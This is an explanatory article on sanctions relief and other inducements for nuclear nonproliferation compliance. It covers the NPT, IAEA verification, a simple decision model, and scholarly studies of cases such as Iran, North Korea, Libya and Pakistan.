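# Sanctions relief and other rewards for nonproliferation compliance

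## Nonproliferation commitments, sanctions and rewards

Rewards for nonproliferation compliance are benefits that governments offer a state for giving up nuclear weapons or not acquiring them. Diplomats and scholars also call them positive inducements. The best known is sanctions relief, which means ending, suspending or waiving economic penalties already in force. Governments have also offered trade, reactors, embassies and promises not to attack. The state or group that makes the offer is the sender, and the state whose behaviour it wants to change is the target. Since the early 1990s the United States and its partners have made such deals with Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Belarus, North Korea, Libya and Iran. Some of these targets handed over everything they had promised. North Korea went on to test a bomb, and the United States and Iran have still not settled the war that began in February 2026.

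All of these deals sit on top of an older and much larger one, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

### The treaty bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The UN's May 2026 press release *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* puts its membership at 191 states. The treaty, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has eleven articles and divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

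Non-nuclear-weapon states carry most of the obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under Article II, they agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all fissionable material in their peaceful nuclear activities.

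Most of what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers states that forgo nuclear weapons is in Article IV. It recognises an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided that the state keeps to the ban on weapons. It also commits all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and know-how, with particular regard for developing countries. Under Article VI, all members, including the nuclear-armed ones, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

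Article IV is loosely worded, and governments have argued over it ever since. It does not mention uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Iran holds that the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment, while the United States has long denied that the treaty grants a specific right to enrich. The duty to share technology is also vague, with no amounts, timetable or named supplier. Article III makes this sharing conditional by forbidding members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. A government that wants foreign nuclear supplies therefore has to let inspectors in, which makes Article IV an early example of a reward tied to compliance.

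Article X of the Nonproliferation Treaty also allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if the member itself decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003.

Relations among NPT members are poor. The review conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Iran rejected language that faulted it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

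### What the IAEA checks

The IAEA predates the NPT, whose terms it verifies. Its statute took effect in 1957, and Article II, in the NPT Briefing Book's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), directs it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. Some members think the agency's inspection work has crowded out its promotion of atomic energy. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July that safeguards take most of the regular budget and leave technical cooperation dependent on extra contributions. Iran has obvious reasons to dislike inspectors, but its complaint concerns the part of the treaty bargain meant to benefit states without nuclear weapons.

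A non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, declares its nuclear material and facilities, and lets inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. States can also accept an additional protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors access to more information and places. The IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force at the end of June 2025. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, regards the agreement and the protocol together as the current verification standard.

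The agency can say more about states that have a protocol. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, each of which had a protocol. It had not finished checking for undeclared activity in 61 other states with protocols. For 31 states without one, it could vouch only for the material they had declared, which does not rule out a secret plant elsewhere.

Any government that rewards compliance needs someone to verify it, and inspectors can lose access when they need it most. In November 2026, CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site* reported that Iran was refusing to let inspectors into an underground site at Isfahan, where highly enriched uranium is thought to be buried.

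### Why enrichment is the sensitive step

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and a weapon usually needs about 90. The usual enrichment machine is the centrifuge, which spins uranium so fast that the heavier isotope moves outwards and can be drawn off. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) explains that the same centrifuges, connected differently, can enrich uranium for reactors or for weapons.

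The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) infographic *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235. Removing 860 of the heavier atoms leaves 140, of which 5 percent are uranium-235. Removing another 105 raises the share to 20 percent, with 35 atoms left. Removing 27 more leaves 8 atoms, 7 of them uranium-235, which is close to weapons grade. According to NTI, the first stage takes 70 percent of the total effort, the second 20 percent and the last 10 percent.

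A country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has done most of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material. At 20 percent, where the IAEA's category of highly enriched uranium begins, it has done about nine-tenths. Iran is thought to hold 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to an IAEA figure cited in WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). The Center estimates that 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is enough for one weapon, so Iran's stock, enriched a little further, would supply about ten.

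The other way to make a bomb is with plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and which a state can separate out afterwards. North Korea started with plutonium, so the reactors in its 1994 deal were of a type less suited to weapons work.

### How sanctions work

Sanctions cut a target off from trade, finance, travel or technology until it changes course. Three kinds of issuer matter here.

The UN Security Council can bind every member state unless one of its five permanent members casts a veto. It adopted Resolution 1718 on 14 October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test, and from 2016 it added restrictions on trade in coal, iron, steel and oil. It passed six resolutions against Iran between 2006 and 2010 (IAEA, 2026). The 2015 nuclear deal set those aside but included a snapback, a procedure that restores lifted sanctions quickly and without a new vote to impose them. In November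 2025, the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board described the old resolutions as back in effect, which Iran, Russia and China reject.

The European Union applies UN sanctions and adds its own, such as its 2012 ban on importing Iranian crude oil. The measures require unanimous agreement among member governments and bind people and companies under EU jurisdiction.

American sanctions rest partly on acts of Congress and partly on presidential orders. A president can revoke the orders but cannot repeal the statutes without Congress, so presidents usually relieve statutory sanctions with a waiver, which temporarily permits what the law forbids without changing the law.

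American sanctions also reach further than those of the other two. Primary sanctions restrict the citizens, companies and banks of the country that imposes them. Secondary sanctions threaten foreign firms and banks with penalties for dealing with the target, even when their own governments allow the business. The threat works because of the dollar. A bank that handles a payment for the target may lose access to the American financial system, which is nearly always worth more to it than the target's business. According to *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021), a policy paper that favours combining sanctions with incentives, Washington put this kind of pressure on Chinese financial firms that helped North Korea evade sanctions. Even so, lax Chinese enforcement helped North Korea, which does more than 80 percent of its foreign trade with China, to withstand the sanctions.

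A state that imposes sanctions can relieve them by enforcing them less strictly, suspending them, narrowing them or abolishing them, and the target will value each of these differently. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported in *US Treasury issues waiver for Iranian oil exports under Islamabad MoU* (2026) that in June 2026 the US Treasury authorised the production, delivery and sale of Iranian oil for 60 days. Barely two weeks later, according to Raufoglu in *US Strikes Iran, Revokes Oil License As Cease-Fire Wobbles*, Washington accused Tehran of attacking merchant ships, launched new strikes and withdrew the permission. Neither the authorisation nor its withdrawal required a legislative vote.

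### Five kinds of reward

The first kind of reward is sanctions relief. The usual example is January 2016, when the UN, the EU and the United States lifted or suspended most of their nuclear-related sanctions on Iran.

Restored trade is a separate reward from sanctions relief, although negotiators often treat it as an automatic result. Lifting a sanction allows companies to sign contracts and banks to clear payments, but does not oblige them to. Trade did resume in Libya, where American oil companies returned within about two years of the government's promise to give up its weapons programmes.

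A third kind, technical assistance, gives the target something it could not easily build or buy. Under the 1994 agreement with North Korea, the United States, South Korea and Japan promised to supply new light-water reactors and fuel oil.

Diplomatic normalization means the return of ordinary relations, such as embassies, official visits and removal from blacklists. The United States restored full relations with Libya in 2006 and took it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. This reward costs the sender little money, but it can do the sender's leaders considerable political damage at home.

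Security assurances are the fifth kind. They are promises not to attack a state that gives up nuclear weapons, or to help it if someone else attacks, and they are weaker than an alliance guarantee. In a joint statement of September 2005, the United States said it had no intention of attacking North Korea with nuclear or conventional weapons. North Korea tested its first bomb thirteen months later. The episode is weak evidence about assurances in general, because the two sides already disagreed about what the rest of the statement meant.

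Unlike the other rewards, sanctions relief gives back only what the sender or its allies had taken away, so it is available only after a period of punishment. *The Art of the Nuclear Deal*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar at Harvard, claims that inducements can work without sanctions and that sanctions can even undermine them. Its example is Libya, but Libya had been under American and UN sanctions for years before it changed course, so the case can hardly show what rewards achieve alone.

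### One-time acts and continuing restraint

Some rewards are given for a one-time act, such as shipping warheads abroad, handing over centrifuges or filling a reactor core with concrete. Inspectors confirm the act, and reversing it would take years or be impossible. Other rewards are given for continued restraint, such as not enriching uranium, testing weapons or expelling inspectors. Because the target can end its restraint at any time, the sender has a reason to keep control of the reward, and the target has a reason to keep its options open.

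The Trump administration described its 2026 offer to Iran as a reward for actions. Iran would get nothing for signing, an official said in IANS's *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies* (2026), but "if they turn over the nuclear material as promised, they'll get something". The oil permission nevertheless came only four days after the signing, when the two sides had just begun a 60-day negotiation over the uranium and other issues. It was therefore not a reward for removing the stockpile.

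Most real bargains combine acts with restraint, and an act can be less final than it looks. Azernews' *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) reported that the minimum in the 2026 text was down-blending, the dilution of highly enriched uranium with depleted uranium, under IAEA supervision. By NTI's figures, uranium diluted to 5 percent still retains about 70 percent of the enrichment work. If the country keeps its centrifuges, the value of the dilution therefore depends on restraint, because the centrifuges must stay idle or under limits. Shipping a warhead to Russia is more final, at least for a state that cannot build a replacement.

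The main bargains, in order:

- Early 1990s: Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, left with Soviet warheads on their territory after 1991, agree to send them to Russia in return for money, help with dismantling and security assurances. The last warheads leave in 1996.
- October 1994: North Korea freezes its plutonium programme under the Agreed Framework, in exchange for fuel oil, reactors and the beginnings of diplomatic recognition.
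- December 2003: Libya renounces its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and the United States lifts sanctions and restores relations in stages.
- July 2015: Iran and six powers conclude the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which trades limits on enrichment for sanctions relief. The United States leaves it in 2018.
- June 2026: the United States and Iran sign an interim memorandum that waives some sanctions without ending them. Washington revokes the oil waiver in July, and Tehran, as IANS's *Iran accuses US of violating June MoU after sanctions relief reversal* (2026) reported, calls this a breach. On 1 December a Qatari official says that mediators are still trying to revive the talks, after what Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026) describes as a months-long impasse.

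## How a reward changes a government's decision

A government that receives one of these offers compares a future with its weapons programme to a future without it. A rough version of the comparison needs only four quantities. V is the value the government's leaders place on the programme, and S is the harm sanctions do to them. R is the extra reward the sender offers beyond lifting sanctions, such as fuel oil or a reactor. p is the leaders' estimate of the probability that the sender will lift the sanctions and deliver the reward if they comply. The units of V, S and R are arbitrary because only their relative sizes matter.

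### The compliance inequality

A target that keeps its programme also keeps the sanctions, so its position is worth V − S.

A target that gives up its programme loses V for certain, and what it gets in return depends on the sender. With probability p, the sender delivers, the sanctions end and the target gets R. With probability 1 − p, the sender does not deliver, and the target is still under sanctions and has no programme, which is worth −S. On average, giving up the programme is therefore worth pR − (1 − p)S.

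The target complies when giving up is worth more than keeping:

pR − (1 − p)S > V − S

Multiplying out the left side gives pR − S + pS. The −S on each side then cancels, which leaves:

p(R + S) > V

A unit of lifted sanctions counts for as much as a unit of new aid. Both are discounted by p, the probability that the sender delivers, but V, the programme's value to the target, is not, because the target gives up the programme before it learns whether the sender will deliver.

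Suppose a government values its weapons programme at V = 6, sanctions do it S = 5 of harm, and it is offered sanctions relief plus a reward of R = 4 for giving the programme up. Keeping the programme is worth 6 − 5 = 1. If the leaders put the probability p that the sender will honour the deal at 0.8, giving up the programme is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 2.2, so they comply. If they put it at 0.5, giving up is worth −0.5, so they refuse, even though the deal would leave them with 4 if honoured in full. They comply only if p is above V/(R + S) = 6/9, or two thirds. Anything that lowers p, such as an approaching election in the sender's country, can therefore lead them to refuse a generous offer.

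Sanctions relief alone is not enough in this example. With R = 0, the condition becomes 5p > 6, which no probability can satisfy. Even a target that is certain of relief gets 0 from complying and 1 from holding out. Relief can work without an extra reward only if sanctions hurt the target more than the programme is worth to it, and even then the target needs some confidence that relief will come. If S were 8, p would have to exceed three quarters.

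Sanctions give the target no reason to comply if it expects them to stay whatever it does. S then counts equally whether the target complies or defies the sender, so it cancels and the condition becomes pR > V, where p now applies only to the reward. With R at 4 and V at 6, the target refuses, and doubling the sanctions would not change its answer. The leverage in sanctions comes from the difference between the harm the target expects if it defies the sender and the harm it expects if it complies. A threat therefore needs an assurance that a state which complies will escape the punishment. Lax enforcement also narrows the difference, because a target that expects sanctions to collapse even if it defies the sender has less reason to comply.

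### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality describes a single exchange with a single decision-maker. Real deals often deliver rewards in stages, so each side can reconsider along the way. A state is also made up of many people, and the political scientist Etel Solingen, in *Sanctions and Inducements*, calls it a fallacy to assume that it has one "evident" preference.

S and R affect a government's decision only as much as its leaders feel them, and leaders may feel them far less than the country does. In *Hard Target*, a study of North Korea, Haggard and Noland (2016) point out that authoritarian governments can push the burden of sanctions onto their citizens. The North Korean leadership survived a famine in the mid-1990s that, by their estimate, probably killed between 3 and 5 percent of the population. They doubt that outside powers could agree on any measure nearly as damaging,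 or that such a measure would make the leadership give way.

Rewards can lose their value in a similar way. Trade and investment bring in money, but they also bring foreigners, information and private wealth, all of which a closed regime may fear. Haggard and Noland report that North Korea's leadership under Kim Jong-il described reform as "honey-coated poison". Suppose the leaders put the political danger of the package worth 4 at 3. R is then only 1 and R + S is 6, so the target does not comply at any p. A richer package of the same type might lower R further.

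Sanctions may also raise V, the value a government places on its weapons program. In *The Logic of Positive Engagement*, the political scientist Miroslav Nincic (2006) argues that foreign pressure can strengthen the motives it is supposed to outweigh. People rally to a government under foreign pressure, and the government can brand its opponents as foreign agents. Smugglers and protected producers profit from shortages and need political allies to keep profiting. Leaders and followers may also grow more attached to a goal once outsiders threaten it, since people generally feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain.

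The size of this effect determines whether more pressure helps. If sanctions rise from 5 to 7 and V stays at 6, the required p falls from 0.67 to 0.55. If the same increase pushes V up to 8, the required p rises to 0.73 and a deal becomes harder to reach. Nincic's evidence consists mainly of histories and remarks by people in the target countries, such as an Iranian researcher who said that American pressure had united Iranians behind the nuclear programme. This evidence makes the effect plausible but does not show that it is usually large enough to cancel out the added pressure.

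### Trading carrots and catalytic carrots

If sanctions can raise V, rewards might lower it. Nincic uses this possibility to distinguish two kinds of reward. A "trading carrot" is exchanged for a specific concession, which adds to R but leaves the regime's motives as they were. A "catalytic carrot" reduces V by changing the politics behind those motives, so that the regime wants the programme less. Nincic (2010) later wrote in *Getting What You Want* that success of the catalytic type makes quid pro quos "less and less necessary". In the worked example, a fall in V from 6 to 3 would halve the required p to one third, and sanctions relief alone would then suffice at any p above 0.6.

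A trading carrot is a reward given in exchange for a concession, such as fertiliser for North Korea in return for a halt to some activity. Nincic argues that such a trade requires the regime to value the reward at least as much as what it gives up, including any standing it loses with core supporters. Both governments must also be able to deliver what they promise. Nincic cites research which finds that influence lasts longest when the reward is goods the target uses up, because it needs more of them, and fades soonest when the reward is equipment that lets the target produce for itself.

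A blocked oil contract is a hypothetical example of the catalytic type. In 1995 Iran's president, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, brokered a multibillion-dollar deal for the American company Conoco to develop offshore fields, but President Clinton blocked it. Nincic thinks the contract could have strengthened the Iranians who cared more about the economy than about revolutionary ambitions. If it had worked, it would have done so by making isolation less profitable and the threat of foreign enemies less believable. This can't be tested because the deal never went ahead.

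The condition Nincic stresses most is "unstable equilibrium", in which a regime's old supporters can no longer keep it secure and it has begun to court people who want contact with the outside world. Both types of reward work better in this state. The catalytic type hardly works otherwise, because a secure regime gives the people who want outside contact no room to influence policy.

Nincic uses Iraq in the 1980s as an example of a secure regime. The Reagan administration took Iraq off the list of terrorist sponsors, restored diplomatic relations and supplied military intelligence and farm credit guarantees, which came to $1.1 billion in both 1988 and 1989. Iraq continued its nuclear and chemical programmes and invaded Kuwait in 1990. Saddam Hussein had oil money, a ruthless security service and no serious rivals, so he did not need American favours to stay in power. Libya's government was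 less secure by the late 1990s, with unemployment near 30 percent, clashes with Islamists and a revolutionary ideology that had lost its appeal. It sought talks and made concessions.

The contrast is suggestive, but instability is hard to identify before the outcome is known. Nincic concedes that a single event or piece of evidence rarely marks the change. An analyst who already knows that Libya yielded and Iraq did not can easily see instability in Libya's regime and stability in Iraq's.

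North Korea in 1994 does not fit Nincic's condition well. Its economy was in deep trouble, but it had no rising merchants or reformist middle class to court, and Nincic does not count its regime as unstable in the required sense. Yet *Engaging North Korea* (2012) records that the Agreed Framework froze the Yongbyon nuclear complex, though it did not dismantle it. Nincic argues that the rewards probably never matched the programme's value to the leadership, and that the later discovery of secret uranium enrichment exposed the weakness of the trade. That may explain why the deal did not last, but a secure regime had still accepted a freeze in return for rewards. Nincic's condition therefore seems to apply strongly to catalytic carrots and only loosely to trades.

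Reardon (2010), in the MIT dissertation *Nuclear Bargaining*, counts North Korea's nuclear freeze as a success for rewards and explains it by factions inside the government. Reardon argues that rewards and sanctions both work when they strengthen factions that favour compliance. Haggard and Noland are not convinced that decisions in such a regime result from competition between interest groups.

### The groups inside the target

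Solingen has developed the factional explanation furthest. *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation* (Solingen 1995) divides the politics of industrialising states between two coalitions. Liberalizing coalitions depend on foreign markets, loans and technology. Nationalist coalitions bring together state industries, producers who fear imports, and religious or ethnic movements that see foreign influence as a threat.

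A bomb programme is a serious political risk for the liberalizers because it endangers the trade and credit that keep them in power. It is much less risky for the nationalists, and they can use it to build support at home. In lecture slides, Solingen describes nuclear programmes as natural allies of inward-looking coalitions, because they support a large technical bureaucracy beyond normal budget oversight and supply nationalist myths. The same offer can therefore succeed or fail depending on who governs.

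Leaving aside the five recognised nuclear powers, Solingen observed that among states that had considered the nuclear option in the three decades before 1995, only those governed by liberalizing coalitions had made effective commitments to give it up. The main examples were South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. South Korea and Taiwan also depended on American protection, which offers a simpler explanation. Solingen replies in *Author's Response* that other protected states, including Pakistan and North Korea, did not renounce the bomb. Solingen argues that Taiwan's rulers gave in easily to American demands because their economic strategy depended on exports and foreign investment. The reply has some force, but it does not show how much each cause mattered where both were present.

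Solingen's advice concerns who receives a reward as much as how large it is. She suggests offering trade benefits, debt relief, investment and selective removal from export-control lists to coalitions that move towards disarmament, and wants the gains to reach beyond the business interests that already support them. Sanctions should fall on the people responsible for the policy. A general embargo hurts the whole population, and rulers can shift the burden onto their opponents, as Saddam Hussein did with the Kurds. It also enriches black-market traders, many of whom have ties to the security forces. Loans can do harm if lenders insist on cutting subsidies and public investment, because the resulting hardship may discredit the politicians who favoured opening up.

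All this requires a liberalizing coalition strong enough to act. A weak coalition cannot easily rebut accusations of selling out, and it may need nationalist partners to govern.

*Sanctions, Statecraft, and Nuclear Proliferation* (Solingen, ed., 2012) applies the argument to Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea, where that condition was hardest to meet. In an interview about the book (IGCC, 2012), Solingen acknowledged that inward-looking autocracies break nonproliferation commitments most often, and so attract the most sanctions and offers, but are the least likely to respond. Solingen nevertheless saw signs that Libya in 2003 and Iraq before the 2003 war had been receptive to the right mixture of sanctions and offers. Libya's Muammar Qaddafi was not receptive in 2011, when the terms would have removed him from power.

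Pakistan is the harder case for Solingen because Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, whom Solingen had listed among the liberalizers in 1995, chose nuclear weapons. Sharif had a base in the business community and a programme of free markets and foreign investment. In 1991 his government had expressed interest in joining the NPT without India if the United States restored aid to Pakistan. He was prime minister again when India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998.

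Washington sent a delegation to persuade Pakistan not to follow India in testing nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan Gets Full-Court Press From U.S. on Tests* quoted an official as saying that the delegation was "not going empty-handed", and there was talk of compensation for F-16 fighters that Pakistan had bought and the United States had blocked in 1990. According to the retired American general Anthony Zinni, in Dawn's *Sharif govt refused to receive US N delegation*, Sharif's government did not want to receive the visitors, and the army chief arranged the meeting. The pro-business civilians were thus less willing than the military to hear the offer, the opposite of what one would expect from Solingen's scheme.

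Pakistan also knew that testing would bring sanctions, because President Clinton had announced them against India on 13 May. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* records that he applied the same ones to Pakistan on 30 May, two days after its first tests. Solingen had called the pattern "not an infallible rule". Sharif may have been too weak at home to hold back after India's tests, but the inequality offers a simpler explanation. If a rival's tests raise V from 6 to 10 while R and S stay at 4 and 5, their total of 9 is less than V even when the target is certain that the sender will keep its word.

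## When rewards have worked, according to comparative studies

Pakistan's refusal in 1998 is a single case, and one refusal can usually be explained once the outcome is known. To learn how often rewards succeed, and with which governments, political scientists have studied a few nuclear programmes closely or run statistics on all of them, though there are few to study. Petrovics's *The Right Tool for the Job* puts the number of states that have pursued nuclear weapons at over thirty, of which nine still have them. According to the Belfer Center's *Deproliferation Dynamics*, a seminar notice, three times as many states have started and stopped a weapons programme since 1945 as have completed one. Stopping is therefore the usual outcome, but how much rewards contributed to it remains an open question.

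### Rewards against sanctions in three countries

Reardon compared American dealings with North Korea, South Korea and Libya. He treats both rewards and sanctions as "issue linkage", in which one state ties something another state cares about, such as trade or military protection, to that state's nuclear conduct. He predicts that rewards will usually work better than sanctions, and that the gap will be wider with adversaries than with allies. He also expects that refusing to talk will backfire and that small agreements will make larger ones easier.

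Allies and adversaries differ in what they have to lose. An ally depends on the sender for trade and protection, so a threat to withdraw them is serious. An adversary usually has little of either left to lose and has already taken steps to protect itself, so the sender is left with military force or sanctions that many countries must agree to join. An adversary also expects the sender to exploit any sign of weakness. Offering a reward avoids some of these difficulties, and the sender can stop delivering it if the target breaks the deal.

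The United States tried both rewards and sanctions with each country over many years, so Reardon could compare different periods within a country as well as different countries. He concludes that rewards produced some compliance in all three, while threats and sanctions worked only in South Korea and provoked escalation in the other two.

South Korea is the least known of Reardon's cases. The American failure in Vietnam made President Park Chung-hee doubt American protection, and in the 1970s he began work on the components of a bomb. The United States escalated its threats until all its cooperation with South Korea was in question, and Park dropped contracts for sensitive nuclear technology. Some scholars date the end of the programme to 1976. Reardon, using a 1978 CIA report that he could not find cited elsewhere, argues that work slowed and became more secret. He argues that it ended only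 when the Reagan administration gave security guarantees and political acceptance to Chun Doo-hwan, who had come to power in a coup.

On this reading, threats led South Korea to pause its nuclear weapons program, and the reward led it to end the program. But Park's assassination came between the two, and Reardon himself calls the change of ruler the most important cause. Chun's insecure new government badly needed American backing, so the same offer might have failed with Park. Reardon also admits that the documents are thinnest for these years.

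Reardon classes the sanctions on Libya as ineffective, but says they gave Washington something to bargain with later, when it could offer to lift them. In the compliance inequality, this means S had its effect through the promise of relief. He thinks other rewards, above all American acceptance of Qaddafi's rule, could have achieved the same result, and says there is no evidence to the contrary. The case could hardly provide such evidence, because sanctions were already in force when the first serious offer came in 1998.

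Reardon's evidence on North Korea can also be read in two ways. He argues that threats were unnecessary in 1994 because North Korea's position had barely changed since 1992 and the final agreement came close to its long-standing demands. If so, the threats did not change North Korea's position, but the United States got the freeze by largely accepting those demands. Reardon calls the study a "plausibility probe", a check on whether the theory deserves a fuller test. Its three cases are all autocracies under dominant leaders, so it cannot support much more than that.

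### Whether an offer needs a threat behind it

Mehta (2020), in *Delaying Doomsday*, disagrees with Reardon about threats. For every state that engaged in nuclear weapons activity, she recorded year by year the political, military and economic rewards it received and the economic and military punishments it faced. She tested six hypotheses statistically and concludes that states are most likely to give up a programme when negotiators combine rewards with penalties and military force remains a possibility. Rewards matter partly because they let leaders present the end of a costly programme as a gain.

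Mehta also finds that changes in leadership matter. In her account, foreign offers and the election of President Hassan Rouhani together opened the way to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. India is her example of failure. American incentives once persuaded it to suspend its weapons work, but it exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and became a full nuclear-armed state in 1998.

Vivek Thangam, reviewing Mehta's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, found the statistics thorough but made two criticisms that bear on the argument about threats. First, Mehta codes sanctions only as present or absent, so penalties on a few individuals count the same as cutting a whole industry off from the world economy. Second, fear of attack is one reason states want nuclear weapons, so if American threats helped to start some of these programmes, a study of how they ended overstates the benefit of threats.

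When the reward is sanctions relief, every case includes both a penalty and a reward. Mehta and Reardon disagree about whether the penalty was needed, and a statistical finding that the combination works does little to settle the question.

### Which rewards go with roll-back

Petrovics uses a finer measure than either of them, testing whether a state's enrichment and reprocessing facilities grow or shrink in the year after it receives a particular reward or penalty. (Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.) Petrovics combined 14 existing datasets covering 1945 to 2012 and scored each laboratory 1, each pilot plant 2 and each industrial plant 3. A rise in a state's total counts as proliferation, and a fall counts as roll-back.

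Petrovics tested ten policies, and these seven are the most relevant to the argument over rewards and threats. Each percentage is a share of the years in which states with weapons programmes faced the policy, or of the years in which they did not.

| Policy | Roll-back followed: with policy / without | Expansion followed: with policy / without |
|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear cooperation agreement | 12% / 5% | 15% / 14% |
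| Limited defence agreement, such as a promise not to attack | 14% / 6% | 14% / 15% |
| New or expanded diplomatic ties | 13% / 7% | 15% / 15% |
| Foreign aid | 6% / 9% | 13% / 16% |
| Nuclear sanctions | 6% / 9% | 16% / 14% |
| Explicit military threat | 8% / 8% | 23% / 14% |
| Military clash | 9% / 6% | 16% / 10% |

In most years nothing changed, whatever other governments did. The high figure for military threats comes from only 26 observations, six of them expansions.

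Several policies often operate at once, so Petrovics also estimated the effect of each with the others held constant. Among the rewards, only civil nuclear cooperation agreements, in which a supplier commits to years of help with peaceful nuclear energy, still had a clear link with roll-back. Such an agreement raised the odds by about 80 percent, which would increase a state's chance of rolling back in a given year from 5 percent to about 9 percent. The estimates for defence agreements and diplomatic ties were positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and foreign aid made almost no difference.

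Petrovics argues that lasting cooperation reassures a government that the sender means it no harm, which weakens its motive to seek a bomb. Aid provides money without that reassurance. Cooperation agreements also tend to require inspections.

Petrovics found that, with other policies held constant, nuclear sanctions had no detectable effect on either the roll-back or the expansion of nuclear programmes. This does not support Petrovics's warning that sanctions may be worse than doing nothing. Military clashes multiplied the odds of roll-back by about 2.8 and the odds of expansion by about 1.9. In an earlier version of the study, which left out the five recognised nuclear powers, the figures were 2.7 and 3.4 (Petrovics 2018). Whether force mainly destroys programmes or mainly provokes them thus depends on which states are in the sample.

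The sample also weakens the findings on rewards. Petrovics's appendix lists 103 years of roll-back, and 58 of them belong to the five recognised nuclear powers, including 19 to the United States. The percentages in the table are based on 77 roll-back years. All the other states together had only 45, so at least 32 of the 77 must come from the nuclear powers. The United States or Britain may close an ageing plant for reasons unrelated to any foreign reward. The nuclear powers are also major nuclear suppliers with many cooperation agreements, which could by itself produce much of the association.

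Another of Petrovics's tests compares each state only with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between states such as Sweden and North Korea. In this test, the effect of cooperation agreements shrinks and, like almost every other effect, can no longer be distinguished from zero. Petrovics considers this implausible and attributes it to the small number of events per state. That is a fair defence of the method, but it leaves the effect of agreements unconfirmed, since states that sign them may have been more inclined to scale back anyway.

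India does not fit the reassurance theory well. The United States was its leading supplier of nuclear technology in the years before its 1974 test, and Petrovics's appendix lists nine years of expansion for India and no years of roll-back. Earlier researchers had warned that civil cooperation spreads skills that a state can use to build weapons if it later faces a grave military threat.

Petrovics also estimates the effect of a cooperative package in 2005, when talks with both Iran and North Korea broke down. A promise not to attack, nuclear cooperation and closer diplomatic ties would together have raised the odds of roll-back by more than 40 percent in Iran and by 25 percent in North Korea. These projections come from an average over many different states, and two of the three measures had no clear effect on their own. Lifting sanctions, which both governments had asked for, is not one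 of the ten policies and appears in the data only as a year without sanctions.

### Buying out a programme before it exists

The studies discussed so far concern states that already had a weapons programme. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, argues that the best time to offer a reward is earlier, before a state has built any enrichment or reprocessing plant. The argument concerns American allies and partners whose civil nuclear programmes are legal under the NPT.

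Volpe argues that the alternatives to rewarding allies are weak. The United States could once refuse to supply sensitive technology, but its nuclear industry has shrunk, and allies can turn to France, Russia and eventually China, which ask for less in return. Sanctions would damage alliances that Washington needs. The remaining option is what Volpe calls "buying out," which means giving an ally a substantial package of political, economic and military assistance in exchange for a commitment not to enrich or reprocess.

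The offer has to come early because a plant is hard to trade away once it is built. By then the state has spent the money, staff and officials depend on the work, and closing the plant means giving up something the public can see, whereas a government that has built nothing gives up only the option to build. In the inequality, V rises with each stage of construction, while R has to come from the same limited budget. Volpe therefore considers Japan and South Korea too far advanced for a buyout and sees more promise in Saudi Arabia and Jordan.

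There is little evidence that a larger package of rewards would persuade more countries to give up enrichment and reprocessing. The Obama administration tried to write a ban on both into its nuclear cooperation agreements, a condition that became known as the "gold standard". The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan accepted it. Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia refused, though Volpe thinks a larger package could persuade two of them. Volpe also expects the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, to resist any legally binding promise to give up a right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and recommends that American negotiators settle for the strictest limits they can get.

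Mattiacci and Jones seem at first to contradict Volpe. They use a statistical model of how states move between having no programme, pursuing a weapon, acquiring one and turning back. They find that states with nuclear latency, the technical capacity to build a bomb, are more likely to pursue one but also more likely to abandon the pursuit. They explain that a state that keeps this capacity gives up less by stopping, because it can restart easily.

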